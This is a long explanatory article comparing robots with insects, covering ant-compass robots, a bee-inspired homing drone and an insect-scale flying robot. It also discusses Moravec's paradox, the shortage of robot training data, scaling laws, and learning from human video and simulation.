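| Flight at insect size | A 1.29-gram robot hovers for ten seconds, powered through a wire | Honeybees fly several kilometres from the hive | Insects |
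| Avoiding obstacles | Drones dodge thrown objects | Bees fly through dense plants | Insects at small sizes |
| Finding the way home | A drone got home from all flights of 30–110 metres and 70% of flights of 200–600 metres | An ant wandered 592 metres and walked straight back | Insects over long distances |
| Learning from few examples | An image classifier scored 73% with five categories | Bees scored 60% with four | Roughly level on this test |
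| Recovering from damage | A six-legged robot with a broken leg found a new gait within two minutes | Ants with shortened legs walked most of the way home | Insects |
| Finding energy | Robot vacuum cleaners drive back to their chargers | Ants find food on a bare salt pan | Insects |
| Surviving for weeks | A solar-powered rover worked on Mars for 14 years, with instructions from Earth | A worker honeybee lives about six weeks in summer | Robots, if human planning is allowed |

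### Robots with an ant's compass

In the 1990s researchers in Zurich built a wheeled robot called Sahabot to test theories about desert ants in the desert. Its compass used sensors for polarised light, like those in an ant's eye. According to the University of Zurich, the robot navigated about as precisely as the ant *Cataglyphis bicolor*. Its precision fell dramatically when it had to work out its direction from its wheels instead. If a wheel slips during a turn, the robot's estimate of its heading becomes wrong, and the error in its position grows with every metre it drives afterwards.

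A second version, Sahabot 2, could also use landmarks to find its goal. An ant uses path integration and landmarks on the same trip, but the team tested the two in separate experiments, as Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*.

AntBot, which Julien Dupeyroux, Julien Serres and Stéphane Viollet built in Marseille, has six legs, is 45 centimetres across and weighs 2.3 kilograms. Their 2019 paper, *AntBot*, describes how it navigates with just 14 pixels. Twelve measure how fast the ground goes by. The other two are ultraviolet sensors that sit behind polarising filters and act as a compass. A motor turns each filter, and the sensor's reading peaks when the filter lines up with the direction in which the light vibrates. The robot uses the angle of that peak to work out which way it is facing. It uses the ratio of the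 two readings because a cloud that dims both equally leaves the ratio unchanged.

This compass is very accurate. IEEE Spectrum's *Robot Attempts to Navigate As Well As a Tiny Desert Ant* gives its median error as 0.02 degrees under a slightly cloudy sky and 0.59 degrees under an overcast one. AntBot also counts its steps. A shorter account by its makers, also titled *AntBot*, covers 130 trials of five versions of path integration that used different combinations of these measurements.

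With the full set, AntBot wandered at random for about 14 metres and returned to its starting point with an average error of 0.67% of the distance, or less than ten centimetres. Dupeyroux, Viollet and Serres put the error at seven centimetres and call this almost 100 times better than civilian GPS, which they say is off by five to 30 metres. That comparison holds only for short walks, because GPS error does not grow with the distance travelled, while an error of 0.67% reaches five metres after about 750 metres.

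AntBot's 14 metres are about 31 times its body length, while desert ants cover up to 100,000 times theirs, according to *Path integration as the basic navigation mechanism of the desert ant* (Ronacher, 2008). Body length is a reasonable yardstick because both the ant and the robot count steps, and each step can add a little error. The centimetre-long ant that AntBot's makers chose for comparison wandered 592 metres in about 20 minutes, then returned to its nest along a nearly straight line of 140 metres. To cover as many body lengths, AntBot would have to walk more than 32 kilometres, and its makers say it would need better motors and a better power supply.

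### A drone that remembers home in 42 kilobytes

Most robots that find their own way build a detailed three-dimensional map, which can take hundreds of megabytes for a single room. A drone that weighs a few grams cannot carry the computer this requires. In 2022 de Croon and colleagues wrote that no study had yet shown insect-inspired navigation working robustly over long distances in large, real environments. In 2026 de Croon's laboratory in Delft came much closer to showing this with a method called Bee-Nav.

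Bee-Nav copies the honeybee's learning flights around its hive:

1. The drone flies a small loop around its home and takes pictures in all directions. Path integration supplies the direction and distance home for each picture.
2. A small neural network learns to produce that direction and distance from the picture alone.
3. The drone flies off to do its job, then uses path integration to come straight back to roughly the right place.
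4. The network takes over and guides the drone the rest of the way in short hops.

The network learns from slightly wrong answers, because path integration drifts during the first loop. The drone can tolerate some error, because any hop less than 90 degrees off course still brings it closer to home if home is far away compared with the length of the hop. In an indoor arena, the network was mostly less than 40 degrees off, and all 48 test flights ended within half a metre of home.

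The whole method also worked, with a 3.4-kilobyte network, on every flight of 30 to 110 metres. At the largest test site, an open field, the team needed a 42-kilobyte network and had to put objects on the ground as landmarks. The drone got home on 80% of flights there in light wind and 50% in strong wind, when gusts tilted its camera. Sun glare also caused errors. These percentages are rough, because the team made only four or five full flights in each setting. One of the longest flights covered about 600 metres and ended with an almost straight return of 150 metres, much like the journey of AntBot's ant.

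Ou and colleagues also estimated how much of its range a robot or insect must know by sight to recover from drift. Their drone, which had no compass, needed to know 3.8% of the area it flew over. Their coarse estimates for insects were 3.4% for honeybees and 7.6% for desert ants. An earlier flying robot with a magnetic compass needed only 0.24%. So drift no longer holds robots back, and a cheap compass would make this drone's path integration better than a bee's.

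The drone still lacks some related abilities that insects have. It can return to only one home, and it cannot yet recognise a charging station and land on it. If it misses its home, it does not search for it, whereas a desert ant does. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* reports that ants search more widely after longer trips, when their errors are larger. The team usually trained the network on a laptop, although training on the drone itself worked indoors.

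### Insect-sized flight, on a wire

Insect-sized robots can already fly like insects for a few seconds. In December 2025, *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot* (MIT News) described one that turned ten somersaults in 11 seconds and flew with speed and acceleration comparable to those of insects. But it depended on cameras around the room to track its position.

The same laboratory has since put the sensors and computer on board. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting robot, which weighs 1.29 grams, about as much as 13 honeybees. Soft artificial muscles flap its wings 330 times a second. One chip measures rotation and acceleration, a second measures height, and a tiny camera measures how fast the ground moves past. The robot estimates its position by path integration, and the estimate drifts by about half a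 centimetre a second. After a minute it could be off by 30 centimetres, which is far too much for landing on a flower.

With its sensors and computers on board, the robot hovered for ten seconds and stayed within a few centimetres of its target. In another test, a person used a joystick to fly it 1.2 metres through some plants and land it on a sunflower, while a desktop computer did the calculations. A wire powered the robot on all of these flights, and according to *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* (Zewe, 2026), it was still connected to an outside power source in November 2026.

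The wire is hard to remove because the robot's wings can lift only about 2.4 grams. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, bringing the total weight to between 2.3 and 2.8 grams. The robot would barely leave the ground, if it could take off at all. The team wants lift to be at least 1.3 times the weight for accurate flight, so it expects to need a robot 15 to 35% larger. However, larger muscles use more power and require a larger battery.

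Even then the flights would be short. Hovering takes 2.04 watts for the muscles and 0.12 for the electronics. A gram of good lithium battery holds about 0.2 watt-hours, which would last five and a half minutes at that rate. The real flight time would be shorter, because this estimate leaves out the extra weight and the energy lost in raising the voltage to the thousand volts or more that the muscles need. Other groups have flown tiny robots without a wire by shining a laser or very bright lamps on them, but those flights were brief and the robots had to stay in the light.

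Bees have a better energy source than battery-powered robots. Sugar holds more than 20 times as much energy per gram as a lithium battery, partly because the oxygen needed to burn it comes from the air. This more than makes up for muscles being less efficient than electric motors. Bees can also refuel at flowers.

Robots this small can't carry the hardware to run large neural networks either. An Nvidia board that was popular for running them on drones weighs 85 grams and uses 7.5 watts, de Croon said in *Look to insects if you want to build tiny AI robots*. The board weighs 66 times as much as the MIT robot.

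### Rubble, broken legs and borrowed antennae

Whether robots match insects on rough ground depends on the size of the gaps they must get through. In 2022 a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people, but a robot of that size cannot crawl through a collapsed building. After an earthquake in Myanmar, rescuers used live cockroaches fitted with infrared cameras, and Hsiao and colleagues report that the insects got through the debris.

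Insect antennae detect odours so much better than artificial sensors that one small drone, the Smellicopter, carries an antenna from a moth. Fins turn the drone to face the wind, so it needs no wind sensor.

Robots come closer to matching insects at avoiding obstacles. Insects see little detail, but some species can detect more than 200 flickers a second, while a typical robot camera takes 30 pictures a second. Event cameras, which report a change at any pixel as soon as it happens, have allowed drones to dodge objects thrown at them. Robots can also copy the movements insects make to see better. A bumblebee sways in front of a gap before crossing it, and one drone finds gaps by bobbing up and down, which makes near surfaces shift more in its view than far ones. But many of these tests took place in rooms with strongly patterned surfaces, where motion is easy to measure. Mistakes also do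 less harm to insects than to robots. Honeybees, for example, sometimes crash when they land, but they are too light to be hurt much.

Robots can adapt to some damage. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues broke or removed legs of a six-legged robot with thousands of gaits prepared in simulation. The robot tried a few very different gaits and found a good limp in less than two minutes. Wittlinger's ants with shortened legs set off for home at once, without such a search, although they stopped short of the nest. Insects can also seal a wound, but a person has to replace a robot's broken leg.

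### Bees against an image classifier

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, suggested that vision programs using about as much computing as a bee's brain were about as good as bees at visual tasks. An intern there, guicost, checked this in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* by comparing a 2004 experiment on bees with a 2019 image classifier.

The bees flew into a maze and saw a picture, then had to choose the match from four other pictures by landing on it. The pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Over three days, each bee earned about 80 rewards for finding exact copies. The experimenters then used new pictures, so that the correct choice matched the first picture only in category. The bees had never practised sorting pictures into categories, but they chose correctly about 60% of the time, when guessing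 would give 25%.

The classifier saw one example from each of five new categories and sorted further pictures with 72.8% accuracy. guicost estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five choices. The classifier was the weakest on a public list and was picked because it came closest to the bees. The best on the list scored around 90%.

To compare computation, guicost estimated that the bee's whole brain performs about 13 billion operations a second and assumed that the third of it most involved in visual learning handled the task. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses about 20 billion operations per picture. The classifier needed about 20 million, or about a thousandth as many.

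The thousandfold advantage is very uncertain. The five seconds and the share of the brain were both guesses. Moravec's lowest estimate for a bee, ten million instructions a second, would give about 17 million instructions per picture and eliminate the classifier's advantage. The bee's brain was also flying the bee through a maze during those five seconds. One reader, who thought the comparison unfair to bees for reasons like this, suggested cutting the factor from 1,000 to 20.

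Comparing the accuracy scores is no fairer. From where they made their choice, the bees saw each picture at only about 20 by 20 pixels. They got only about 60% right even when the pictures were exact copies of ones they had trained on, so poor eyesight probably limited them more than poor learning. A bee may also recognise the right picture and fly somewhere else. The classifier had trained on thousands of labelled pictures to do exactly this task, and the estimate leaves out the computing used for that training. Evolution gave the bee a head start as well, but nobody knows how much it helped with these pictures.

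Later vision networks compare better with insects. *Mind the (Data) Gap* (2025) found that simple classifiers built on top of these networks kept improving as the number of labelled examples grew, while chatbots that accept pictures stopped improving early. Software modelled on insects can also learn from few examples. Opteran, a company that sells bee-inspired navigation, told Fortune (2022) that its system recognised more than 70% of handwritten digits after one example of each. Opteran employs one of the 2022 review's authors.

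The comparison makes it hard to argue that robots fall short of insects because they cannot learn to recognise things from a few examples. It does not show whether bees or machines learn more efficiently.

### Where machines are far ahead

Robots can lift cars, haul ore and run 100 metres in under nine seconds. A chip does successive calculations millions of times faster than a neuron can fire, which is why machines can do long arithmetic and prove theorems, which no insect can do. A drone with a satellite receiver can find its position anywhere outdoors, even in places it has never been.

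Machines can also pass on everything they learn, because a company can copy a robot's trained network to a thousand identical robots in an afternoon. A honeybee that finds a good patch of flowers can dance to show other bees its direction and distance, but those bees still have to learn for themselves how to handle the flowers.

### All of it in one small body

Each row of the table describes a different robot. AntBot has an excellent compass but cannot get its own energy. The Delft drone can find its home but not its charger, and the MIT robot is the right size for a flower but needs a wire. An ant has to be good enough at everything in the table except flying, with one body and one brain. Robots have yet to match this combination, but insects are not better at every ability, or even at most of the ones that engineers have worked on.

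Combining the parts in one robot is harder than obtaining them, because each part adds weight and uses power. The MIT team's sensors and computer weigh only a quarter of a gram, yet the team had to redesign the wings and muscles to carry them. Adding a charging system or a better camera would require another redesign.

How much the shortfall matters depends on whether the robot has to be small. NASA's Mars rover Opportunity, which landed in 2004, weighed about 185 kilograms. It ran on solar power and drove some 45 kilometres, with nobody there to repair it. It lasted many times longer than any worker bee lives, but people on Earth decided where it should go and what to do when it got stuck. A robot that can be this large mainly lacks the ability to make those decisions itself for weeks, and better AI could supply much of that ability. Better AI would help a robot bee far less, because its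 battery would run out within minutes.

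## Why do machines find proofs easier than housework, and can more data change that?

By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems. A few years later, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected programs like these to cameras and robot arms. Moravec recalled that the results were a shock, because the reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely.

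In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec generalized this into what people now call Moravec's paradox. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) reprints more of the passage, including his impression that some people who wrote reasoning programs thought roboticists did badly because they were less clever.

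Minsky put it as "easy things are hard". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the example of charades, a party game that takes acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking. But the idea had critics from the start. Wikipedia's *Moravec's paradox* quotes Allen Newell, who in 1983 called it a myth that higher reasoning was easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were very hard.

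### A billion years of practice

Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. The parts of the brain that see and move have had about a billion years to improve, he wrote, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice how difficult it is. Reasoning feels hard because people are still bad at it, so a machine can match them at it much more easily.

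This explains well why people misjudge difficulty, but it is less reliable as a rule about what is hard for machines. Path integration is far older than humanity, yet AntBot does it with 14 pixels. Computers proved theorems more than sixty years before they could hold a sensible conversation, even though language is about as recent as abstract thought.

The second part of the paradox was that reasoning needs very little computing while perception and movement need an enormous amount. That was true of programs that played draughts, but the models that now prove open theorems are large language models. Even GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, while the robot model π0.7 has about five billion. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that a robot model with one billion parameters soon stopped learning from extra data, while one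 with seven billion, still small for a language model, kept improving. The company sees an echo of Moravec's paradox in this result.

The human genome is also too small to hold anything like a recording of evolution's "billion years of experience". It has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte. People inherit a body, some reflexes and a brain that learns quickly, and engineers may find other ways to make a machine learn quickly.

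### Which tasks people compare

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would involve rating how hard a fair sample of all tasks is for people and for machines, then checking whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. Researchers have instead generalised from the tasks they find interesting.

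Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses. Programmers handle thousands of these without writing papers about them. Other tasks, such as predicting hit songs or reading an undeciphered script, are hard for both, and few serious researchers work on them. If people ignore these two groups, the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, and Moravec's paradox looks like a law. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a forum post, makes a similar point about which examples come to mind.

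Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a weaker claim, that difficulty for people is at best weakly related to difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline every cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. This version avoids Narayanan's objection because it doesn't require human and machine difficulty to be opposites. But it is much less useful for forecasting, because if the two are barely related, we can infer almost nothing about when a robot will be able to clear a table from the fact that a child can.

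Narayanan notes that people used to cite computer vision as a prime example of Moravec's paradox, but stopped after the breakthrough of 2012, which relied mostly on ideas older than Moravec's book. Narayanan thinks a similar breakthrough in robotics could come at any time, and that the paradox therefore gives people with physical jobs "false comfort".

He was also sceptical about reasoning, and wrote in January 2026 that AI was nowhere near replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. That was too cautious for mathematics, where AI has since proved famous open conjectures. But these proofs fit his suggestion that AI reasons best where something can check its answers, as in chess, because proofs can be checked too.

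### Examples to copy and answers to check

People have written down an enormous number of mathematical arguments, and a computer can check whether a new one is correct. Housework has neither advantage. Millions of people load a dishwasher every evening, but nobody records the angle of each finger joint or how hard the thumb presses on a wet plate. A video shows the plate and the hand, but not the commands a robot's motors would need.

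Housework is also slow to check. A proof-checking program can accept or reject an attempt without anyone watching, so a model can practise on a huge scale. A robot learning to load a dishwasher needs somebody to unload it and look for chipped plates. If loading takes three minutes and unloading takes two, the robot gets 288 attempts a day, and a million attempts would take nearly ten years.

Either an automatic check or plenty of examples can be enough. Google DeepMind trained a Go program without human examples, using only games against itself, because the rules determine who won. Language models learned to write decent essays without an automatic check because they had so many to imitate. Simulation makes it easy to check each attempt when a robot is learning to do a backflip. A company that sorts parcels gets plenty of recordings, and a robot can detect whether it has dropped something.

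This explanation covers more cases than the evolutionary one. It also predicts that AI will struggle with some office work. Narayanan points out that an AI cannot write a million legal arguments and find out at once which ones would persuade a judge. The explanation is also more useful to engineers, who can collect examples and build better checks but cannot change how long ago a skill evolved.

### The 100,000-year data gap

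In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, a 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings he knew of covered about one year.

The reading time is easy to check for text alone. According to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, or pieces of words. Take 30 trillion, and count a token as three-quarters of a word:

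- 30 trillion tokens are about 22.5 trillion words.
- At 250 words a minute, they would take 90 billion minutes to read.
- A year has about 526,000 minutes, so a reader who never slept would need about 171,000 years.

With half as many tokens the answer is 86,000 years, so Goldberg's round number is reasonable. His figure for robots is reasonable too. Physical Intelligence gathered about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year for its first model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post in the robotics newsletter It Can Think. That is 1.1 years of continuous recording.

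Goldberg concluded that at this rate a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years, though he did not mean this as a forecast. According to The Robot Report, he was disagreeing with technology leaders such as Elon Musk, who expect humanoids to perform surgery or serve as butlers within a few years.

The gap shrinks quickly with more robots. A fleet of 10,000, all recording day and night, would gather 100,000 years of experience in ten years. If each robot worked a 40-hour week, gathering that much would take 42 years. Remote control is also clumsy and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. If half were, the wait would be 84 years. It Can Think guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year would cost about $1 billion, so 100,000 robot-years would cost around $100 billion.

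Companies have also begun to collect data much faster than they did when Goldberg was writing. The largest open collection of robot recordings has only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*, but private companies have far more. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes half a million hours of recordings from wearable devices, and Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on a million hours of video from wearable cameras.

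| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest open robot dataset, September 2026 | 3,500 | 0.4 | Robots |
| Physical Intelligence's first model | 10,000 | 1.1 | Robots |
| Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters, over four years | 193,000 | 22 | Robots |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | People |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | People |
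| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | 1,000,000 | 114 | People |

Dyna's collection is still about 880 times too small by Goldberg's standard. If the largest collection doubled in size every year, it would meet that standard in just under ten years.

The biggest collections grew from recordings of people rather than robots. In May 2026 a start-up called Shift offered to clean any apartment in New York City for free. Its cleaners wore baseball caps with cameras under the brims, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robot makers.

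### Is an hour of reading worth an hour of folding?

Goldberg's comparison assumes that a robot needs about as many hours of experience as a person would need to read a language model's training text. Nobody has shown that this is true, and how fast people read has no bearing on how much a machine learns from a page.

It Can Think counts tokens instead. A robot's camera might take ten pictures a second, but each is nearly the same as the one before, so the post assumes each adds only one useful token. At that rate, a robot would need about 6,300 years to record two trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. The post raises this to 70,000 robot-years to allow for wasted time. But a picture contains hundreds of tokens. If 100 of them were useful, the estimate would fall to 700 robot-years, and nobody has measured which figure is closer.

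The post then divides 70,000 robot-years by 1,000 robots, by ten because simulation would supply most of the data, and by ten again for video of people. This leaves 0.7 years, or about eight months. Without the two factors of ten, the same fleet would need 70 years. Those factors come from the mixtures of data used in earlier experiments, which don't show that a simulated hour can replace a real one. If simulation and video teach the same things, their savings can't be multiplied together. According to the post, the method may also fail if the hard part is contact between the gripper and the object.

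A model can be useful without the biggest training set. GPT-3 was far less capable than today's models, but companies found commercial uses for it. It learned from about 300 billion tokens, which would take a person some 1,700 years to read. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording continuously would collect 1,700 years of recordings in about two months. A robot can also start from a network that has already learned from text and pictures what a sweet potato is, so it has less to learn from the recordings.

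More data may help robots less than it has helped language models. Text covers a wide range of subjects, while a year of data from a robot sorting parcels is mostly repetitive. Robots also have less room for error, because a robot that is a centimetre off can drop a glass, whereas a mistake in a sentence is often harmless.

People learn from much less data. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than half the hours of data Generalist had collected by November 2025, and can load any dishwasher. Better ways of learning may therefore close part of the gap without 100,000 years of recordings. That figure is better read as a measure of how little robot data there was in 2025 than as an estimate of how much robots need.

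### More demonstrations on real robots

More robot data clearly helps, but adding more of the same kind of recording eventually stops helping. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used teleoperated demonstrations to teach a two-armed robot to fold clothes. The robot succeeded 34% of the time with 30 hours of demonstrations and 84% with 120 hours. Another 40 hours brought no improvement (82%).

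The team thinks the remaining failures came from situations that skilled operators never get into. Someone who folds well never shows the robot what to do with a sleeve caught under the collar. So the team let the robot work by itself and had a person take over whenever it went wrong, fix the problem and hand back control. Three rounds of training on these corrections raised the success rate from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. The 58% came from a different starting model, trained on ten kinds of subtask, so the corrections can't be credited with a nine-point gain over the 84%. Still, training on corrections led to a higher success rate than ordinary demonstrations had reached.

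Data from new places can also help. Physical Intelligence reported in February 2026 that adding recordings from Weave, a company that ships robots to customers, reduced missed grasps by 42% and halved the number of times a person had to step in.

Robots need far more data to learn precise work. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 models in simulation on tasks such as putting a square peg in a square hole, and varied the gap between the peg and the hole. Doubling the number of training demonstrations cut failures by about 39% when the gap was ten millimetres, but by only 12% when it was four. Based on their fitted curves, halving the failures would take about 2.6 times as many demonstrations for the loose peg and 38 times as many for the tight one.

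They summarised the cost of precision in a formula:

log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

Here *N* is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, *P* is the gap, and *m* and *n* are constants fitted to the results. The tightest gap the system can manage is *c*, which was 2.35 millimetres for the peg. As *P* gets close to *c*, the fraction grows without limit, and so does *N*. No number of demonstrations would get this robot below 2.35 millimetres, but a better camera position or better demonstrations could. Factory robots have worked to much finer tolerances for decades, using programs based on geometry and force instead of demonstrations. The formula describes one learning method in a simulator and may not hold for models with broad earlier training.

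### Scaling laws for robots

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model will improve with more data or computing power. Such laws gave language-model companies the confidence to spend heavily, because they could estimate the result before they paid for it. Generalist said in November 2025 that it had found one for robots:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*<sub>c</sub> / *D*)<sup>α</sup>

*L* is the model's error when it predicts the next movement in a recording, *D* is the amount of earlier training data, and *D*<sub>c</sub> and α are constants fitted separately to each job. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth. The error would keep falling as data was added, but each further cut of a fifth would take ten times as much data as the last.

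The law predicts error, but customers care whether the robot folds the shirt, and it is not settled how closely the two are linked. Xu, Xu and their colleagues chose not to use prediction error in their peg experiments because it did not reliably match success. Researchers led by Nvidia found that it matched success well in their experiments, which used video of people. Generalist also ran blind tests on real robots and found that more training beforehand raised the success rate.

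In the same announcement, Generalist said that robotics was "no longer limited by data". It was then adding 10,000 hours of recordings a week, a rate at which it would take nearly 1,700 years to meet Goldberg's standard. The company also found that the quality and variety of recordings mattered more than the volume, so by its own evidence a firm can have many hours of recordings and still lack the kinds it needs.

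Generalist's later results support its optimism better. It compared three models on servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. A version with no earlier training succeeded 19% of the time on average, the November 2025 model 64%, and GEN-1, from April 2026, 99%. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each result. The rise from 19% to 64% shows the value of the earlier training, but the rise to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 also had new training methods and practised by trial and error.

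GEN-1.5, which came out in August, can copy a task after a single demonstration lasting three to twelve seconds. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% success on ten tasks after one demonstration, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of demonstrations. The tasks were short, such as unzipping a pencil pouch or taking money out of a wallet. Still, robots now need much less data for each new task than before, which Goldberg's calculation does not take into account.

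### Recording people instead of robots

YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's count, and much of it shows people cooking and folding laundry. He doubted that robots could learn much from it, because software cannot accurately recover the three-dimensional movement of fingers from a flat picture. He did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future.

Nvidia's researchers tried it with first-person video, in which the hands are usually in view. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of this video, covering more than 6,000 tasks in homes, shops and factories. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The estimates were noisy, as Goldberg had predicted.

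Even so, the recordings helped. The team trained models on different amounts of video and then gave each model a small set of robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task. The five tasks included taking one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The scores give credit for partial progress (picking up a single card earns 0.5), so 0.71 does not mean the robot completed the task in 71% of attempts.

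Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours takes a little over four doublings, so each doubling added just under 0.1. If the trend continued, three more doublings, to 160,000 hours, would bring the robot close to a perfect score on these five tasks. That is a big assumption, since the last part of a task is often the hardest. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, says nobody knows how much of the gain depends on the robot's hand closely resembling a human one. Zheng and colleagues also found a large gain on a Unitree robot with three-fingered hands, though the training data included some recordings from that robot.

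Even with the video, the model still needed robot data. For tasks the robot had never practised, the team gave the model about 50 hours of people working in the robot's camera setup and four hours of the robot itself. It could then fold a shirt after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88, but it failed when those hours were left out.

Physical Intelligence has found something similar. When its model had little or no earlier training on robot data, it represented images of human hands and robot hands largely separately, and learning from one did not carry over to the other. As the robot training became more varied, the two representations began to overlap and transfer improved. Generalist and Dyna, by contrast, used no robot data in their models' initial training. Generalist's recordings include people using hand-held grippers, which look and move more like a robot's, and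 this may be why its model doesn't need robot data at that stage.

Whether such recordings are more useful than teleoperation depends on whether robots are available where the data is needed. *FOMI* (2026) tested a tool for recording demonstrations without a robot. With 25 demonstrations per task, a model trained on the tool's recordings succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 70.5% for one trained by teleoperation. The tool could record about 53 demonstrations in the half hour it takes to collect 25 by teleoperation, which would give a success rate of around 60%. With 100 of the tool's recordings, which take about an hour to make, the model reached 78.4%. A laboratory with a spare robot should therefore use teleoperation, but a company that wants recordings from 1,000 homes will find it far easier to post people the tool.

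Dyna makes the boldest claim for video. It says extra video raised its robots' success rate on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80 and 90%, with the same amount of robot data for each task, and that it has not seen the gains level off. This would be strong evidence that video can help close the data gap, but it comes from a press release by a company that sells robots. Independent tests on tasks Dyna did not choose would be much more convincing.

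### Practice in simulation

A simulated robot can get years of practice in a few hours, but this works much better for walking than for handling objects, because the contact involved in handling is hard to simulate. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Learning by trial and error has another problem that more accurate simulated physics would not solve. A simulated robot that starts with random movements may never hit a nail with a hammer, and training has nothing to reinforce until the robot succeeds once. In a 2017 experiment described by Understanding AI, researchers could not get a robot to learn hammering when it scored only for driving in the nail. With extra points for intermediate steps, such as picking up the hammer, it learned in 50 hours but hammered awkwardly. When it started from 25 human demonstrations, it learned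 in about six hours and hammered better.

Simulation can also multiply existing demonstrations. MIT's *Simulation-based pipeline tailors training data for dexterous robots* describes software that turned 24 human demonstrations into thousands of simulated ones. After training on them, a simulated hand turned a block to the right position 81% of the time.

The number of different simulated scenes seems to matter more than the number of demonstrations. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) tested this with cup stacking. When the researchers added demonstrations to a fixed set of simulated scenes, the success rate rose and then levelled off. When they instead spread 1,000 demonstrations over more scenes, from ten up to 1,000, the robot's performance in scenes it had not seen kept improving.

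The Allen Institute for AI took this idea much further and generated 5,704 hours of practice across 94,200 simulated environments. A real robot trained on this data could do several jobs with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers did not try cloth, rope or food, or fitting a peg into a hole, and said these remained an open challenge. Most chores involve at least one of them, so for now simulation helps mainly with the parts of housework that were already easiest.

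### The debate in Atlanta

In May 2025 the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), the field's largest research conference, ended with a debate on whether the statement "Data will solve robotics and automation" is true or false. *Science Robotics* later published the debate under that title (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). One attendee recalled that most of the live audience leaned towards "false".

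Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, argued for training robots on data. Equations work well in controlled places, she said, "but the moment we step outside, those assumptions collapse." No one can describe the physics of a pile of laundry in enough detail to program a robot from it. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, her team attaches sensors to volunteers who chop vegetables and pour liquids, and records how they move, where they look, and how hard their fingertips press.

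Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, supported her with the example of a robot that cores and slices apples. No two apples have the same shape or firmness. Engineers used to program by hand what a robot should do when something slipped. As Tedrake's team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes without that programming. He compared this to how language models improved.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for mathematical models. Kaelbling worried that systems nobody understands may work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where people could get hurt. Billard said robotics differs from language because real data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly. Park said that physics and biology supply principles of motion, force and control that learning from data alone cannot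 fully capture, and that good models can guide which data to collect. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech preferred to combine models with learning from data.

Billard's point about scarcity is weaker than it was. In August 2025 the largest teleoperated collection Goldberg knew of covered about a year. A year later Dyna had 114 years of video, though it showed people at work, not robots. Kaelbling's point has not weakened in the same way, because a bigger training set does not let anyone predict when a robot will fail. The peg experiments also partly support her side, since a better sensor improved the robot's performance when more data could not.

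Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with the enthusiasts about how to get the data. He proposes combining learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning methods based on geometry and physics that engineers can test one part at a time. The combination can make a robot reliable enough at one job to sell. Once sold, the robot collects data as it works, and its maker uses the data to teach it related jobs.

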